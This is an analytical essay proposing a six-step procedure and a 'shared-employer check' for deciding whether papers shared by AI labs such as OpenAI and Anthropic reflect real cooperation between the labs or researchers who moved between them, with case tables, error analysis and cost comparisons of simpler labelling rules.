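For 2026, NeurIPS requires the final version of a paper to include a statement of competing interests covering the previous 36 months. Jobs at companies can count, unless the author already lists the organisation as the primary affiliation. Someone who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and listed only "Anthropic" might therefore have to disclose the earlier job. An analyst could use these statements to find people who changed jobs, even on papers without footnotes.

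### A procedure in six steps

We know of no established method for dating affiliations on papers shared by AI labs. The procedure proposed below combines the evidence from the cases.

1. Find the day on which the paper first became public. This is usually the date of the first preprint version and not of the conference.
2. Build a dated job history for each author. Use company announcements and news reports from the time where possible, then OpenReview and ORCID, then LinkedIn. Record a range if the exact date is unknown.
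3. Assign each author to the employer where they did most of the work. Start with footnotes such as "Work done while at OpenAI". If there are none, use acknowledgements, announcements and clues in the research, such as the release dates of the models it tested. Rely on the printed employer only when nothing better is available.
4. Run the shared-employer check. Take the labs printed on the paper or, if it names only one, the authors' employers at release. For each pair of labs, set aside every author who had worked at both before release. The paper passes if at least one author remains on each side.
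5. Look for evidence from the labs, such as matching announcements, thanks to both employers or an exchange of access.
6. Give the paper one of four labels.

The labels are:

- *One lab's work with movers*, if all the authors from AI labs did the work at the same lab.
- *Cooperation between institutions*, if people at two labs did the work and there is evidence that both labs took part. An exchange between labs gets this label even if it names no authors.
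- *Personal tie*, if people at two labs did the work, but the paper fails the shared-employer check and there is no sign that the labs were involved.
- *Undetermined*, if the paper passes the check but neither lab is known to have said anything about it, or if there is too little evidence of where the authors worked.

The shared-employer check can correct papers that have no footnotes. It would give the right answer for Codex even if Chen and colleagues had left out the sentence about OpenAI.

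The date the research ended would be a better cut-off for the check than the release date. Someone may move from one partner lab to the other while a joint paper is waiting to come out, and the check would then wrongly set that person aside. But the end date is rarely public, so the release date is a workable substitute. If a footnote shows that such an author did the work at the first lab, the analyst should keep them in.

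Conference software already does something close to the shared-employer check. The sample code in *How to create your own conflict policy*, a guide to OpenReview, lists each person's institutions from email addresses and job history. The code in a second guide, *How to compute conflicts between users*, compares these lists and returns anything an author and a reviewer have in common. ACL Rolling Review's *Declaring A Conflict Of Interest* describes a similar check for language-processing research, with email addresses as a fallback.

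An analyst could run this code on pairs of coauthors, but would have to change it in two ways. The code looks for any institution that two people share, so it could flag an OpenAI researcher and an Anthropic researcher because both once worked at Google. That is irrelevant to whether either of them moved between OpenAI and Anthropic. It also lets the user choose how many years to search but sets no end date, so for a 2017 paper the analyst would first have to delete every job that began after the paper's release.

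### Results for each case

| Case | Where the authors did the work | Shared-employer check | Evidence from the labs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016 | Google and OpenAI, with two universities | Passes, with three Google authors and one OpenAI author | Both announced it | Cooperation between institutions |
| Human-preferences paper, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Passes, with three authors on each side | Both announced it | Cooperation between institutions |
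| Codex, 2021 | OpenAI | Fails, with no Anthropic authors left | None known from Anthropic | One lab's work with movers |
| AlphaFold2, 2021 | DeepMind | Not needed | Not needed | One lab's work, with moves after release |
| Unsolved Problems in ML Safety, 2021 | Google and OpenAI, with Berkeley | Probably passes, with one author on each side | None known | Undetermined |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | OpenAI | Fails, with no Anthropic authors left | None known from Anthropic | One lab's work with movers |
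| Weak-to-Strong Generalization, 2023 | OpenAI | Not needed | Not needed | One lab's work, with moves after release |
| Sparse autoencoders, 2024 | OpenAI | Fails, with no Anthropic authors left | None known from Anthropic | One lab's work with movers |
| LLM Critics, 2024 | OpenAI | Fails, with no Anthropic authors left | None known from Anthropic | One lab's work with movers |
| Prover-Verifier Games, 2024 | OpenAI | Fails, with no Anthropic authors left | None known from Anthropic | One lab's work with movers |
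| OpenAI–Anthropic model tests, 2025 | Each lab tested the other's models | Impossible without participants' names | Both published results and relaxed safeguards | Cooperation between institutions |
| Stress-Testing Model Specs, 2025 | Anthropic and probably Thinking Machines Lab | Fails, with no Thinking Machines authors left | None known | Personal tie |
| DiffusionGemma, 2026 | Google | Fails for Discovery Loop, if sponsors count as authors | None known from Discovery Loop | One lab's work with movers |

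Codex, InstructGPT and the three OpenAI preprints from 2024 fail the check because everyone who links them to Anthropic moved there from OpenAI. For Codex, the check removes all 212 author pairs.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" passes with all three of its Google–OpenAI author pairs, because nobody on either side is known to have worked at both labs by June 2016. If the check wrongly included later jobs, it would exclude Amodei and Chris Olah, who both went on to join OpenAI, and leave Dan Mané as the only Google author, in one pair. Mané's career is also the hardest to trace among the six authors, and one unrecorded job at OpenAI would then make a real joint paper fail.

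The human-preferences paper passes even if the analyst treats DeepMind as part of Google. Amodei would no longer count because he had come to OpenAI from Google Brain. Christiano and Tom Brown at OpenAI would still pair with three authors at DeepMind, making six pairs instead of nine.

The label for *Stress-Testing Model Specs* is the least certain of those based on the check. If John Schulman finished his part before leaving Anthropic, the right label would be one lab's work with movers. Neither label means that the two companies cooperated.

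The same label can also cover very different amounts of cooperation. In 2016, researchers at two labs wrote a list of problems together, with their employers' approval. In 2025, two companies let each other test their models with some protections relaxed. Anyone using these labels to rank how closely labs cooperate would need to check what each lab contributed.

### When the check gives the wrong answer

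A paper can pass the shared-employer check without any agreement between labs. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" lists Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI. Neither is known to have worked at the other's lab before 2021, so the paper probably passes. But its first author, Hendrycks, was at Berkeley, and Carlini and Schulman could have joined his project without their employers arranging anything.

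Passing the test rules out job changes as the only reason for the link, but it doesn't show what created the link. The result also depends on complete job histories. When there is only one author on each side, a single short, unrecorded job could change it.

A real joint project can also fail the check. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agree to run a study together, and Anthropic assigns two former OpenAI employees because they already know the other team. The check would exclude both, leaving nobody from Anthropic. The analyst would then wrongly call the project a personal tie, unless the labs had announced it.

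This mistake is more likely for short author lists and for labs that exchange many staff. If a hypothetical 20% of Anthropic's researchers had once worked at OpenAI, and nobody had moved the other way, a joint paper with one randomly chosen Anthropic author would fail 20% of the time. With three such authors it would fail 0.8% of the time, since all three would have to be former OpenAI staff. The real failure rate would probably be higher than this calculation gives for any share, because former colleagues are more likely than strangers to start a project together.

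The check therefore works worst on OpenAI and Anthropic, the pair for which analysts most need it. If most papers shared by the two labs fail the check, analysts need other evidence to tell whether the labs rarely cooperate, because the author lists cannot settle it.

### How far back a shared job should count

So far the check has counted any earlier job at the other lab, however long ago it ended. An analyst could instead ignore jobs that ended more than two or five years before release. NeurIPS uses the last three years of job history to find conflicts of interest, while the sample code in *How to compute conflicts between users* uses the last five.

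The next table applies the three limits to people whose earlier jobs matter in the cases. The last two rows are hypothetical, because OpenAI's report on the 2025 tests names no participants.

| Person and case | Time since leaving the other lab | Two-year limit | Five-year limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic authors, Codex | Roughly six months | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
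| Amanda Askell, InstructGPT | About 13 months | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
| Leike, three preprints from 2024 | About three to nine weeks | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
| Schulman, Stress-Testing Model Specs | At least eight months | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
| Leike, if he took part in the 2025 tests | 15 months | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
| Amodei, if he took part in the 2025 tests | Four years and eight months | Kept | Set aside | Set aside |

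None of the labels changes. Everyone whose departure creates a doubtful link had left the other lab less than 14 months before the paper came out, so even the two-year limit covers them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the human-preferences paper pass under all three limits. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" does too, as far as its authors' careers are known.

These cases are a weak test of the limits, because many of them were noticed through recent departures. The choice of limit will matter more as the labs grow older. Most of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI by early 2021. If one of them published with someone at OpenAI in December 2026, that person would stay in the check under a two-year or five-year limit but would be set aside if there were no limit.

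The right limit depends on what the analyst wants to rule out. A two-year limit should catch most leftover projects, since the longest wait in these cases was about 13 months and even the estimate for DeepMind with a full embargo was 15 months. Someone who left six years ago is very unlikely to be finishing an old paper but may still be working with an old friend, so an analyst who wants to identify papers that depend on personal relationships should set no limit.

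A sensible approach is to run the check both with and without the two-year limit. Papers that fail both times probably reflect leftover work or recent ties. Papers that fail only without the limit deserve a closer look, because they may be new projects between people who first met as colleagues. If the job histories give only years, the analyst should treat any case near the limit as uncertain.

### The cost, and when a simpler rule is enough

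The analyst rarely needs to trace every author's career. A paper passes as soon as the analyst finds one person on each side who had never worked at the other lab. It fails once the analyst has set aside everyone from one lab, so it makes sense to start with the lab that has fewer authors. If each author takes 15 minutes, tracing all 58 on Codex would take more than 14 hours, while tracing the four from Anthropic would take an hour.

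The 2018 follow-up to the human-preferences paper passes once two of its six authors have been checked. Shane Legg of DeepMind is not known to have worked at OpenAI before then, nor Amodei at DeepMind.

Cottier and colleagues had about 2,400 publications that involved more than one of their selected companies. Even with this shortcut, checking two authors on each would take about 1,200 hours. A random sample of 200 would take about 100 hours and estimate the failure rate to within about seven percentage points. Papers that fail take longer than these figures assume if the smaller side has several authors.

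Automatic labelling costs far less. For *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal spent $19.62 to classify all their preprints with a language model. With the help of email addresses, it was right on 93 of 100 papers they checked by hand. But a 7% error rate is high when the papers of interest are rare, as they are in Cottier and colleagues' data. The model dated from 2024, and newer ones should read affiliations more accurately, but no model can determine when a researcher left a lab if nobody has published the date.

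Simpler rules can be compared on the 11 papers in the results table that have named authors and a label other than "undetermined". Each rule should identify the papers on which two labs cooperated.

| Rule | Papers it gets wrong | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Printed employers only | 2 of 11: Codex and Stress-Testing Model Specs | A program can do it |
| Printed employers, corrected by footnotes | 1 of 11: Stress-Testing Model Specs | Someone reads the title pages |
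| Employers at release | 6 of 11, or 7 if DiffusionGemma's sponsors count as authors | Someone traces every author |
| Current employers | Probably all 11 | Someone looks up every author |

Using current employers gives the worst results, with false cooperation on nine papers and the wrong labs on the other two. For example, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would link Anthropic to Thinking Machines Lab. Using employers at release takes much more work than using printed employers and still gives worse results. Job histories help only if the analyst uses them to find out where people did the research, or to set aside people who moved.

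Reading the footnotes improves accuracy the most for the time it takes. It adds a few minutes per paper and corrects the largest error in the set, which is in Codex. The result partly reflects OpenAI's habit of printing old employers, since six of the 11 papers came from OpenAI alone and five of those six list everyone under OpenAI. At a lab that printed new employers without a note, printed labels would be much less accurate, and the shared-employer check would be worth the extra time.

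Printed employers are good enough for ranking labs by how much they publish, or for measuring how often companies work with universities, if movers between rival labs are a small part of the total. They are also good enough when a plausible number of errors could not change the answer. If one pair of labs has 40 shared papers and another has five, the first still has more even if four fifths of its papers are leftovers and none of the second's are.

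For a claim about two particular labs, especially OpenAI and Anthropic, an analyst should run all six steps on every paper the labs appear to share. The analyst should also look for announcements and exchanges that never led to a joint paper, because a search that starts from author lists will not find them. For a dozen papers with two to four authors to trace on each, the check would take six to twelve hours.
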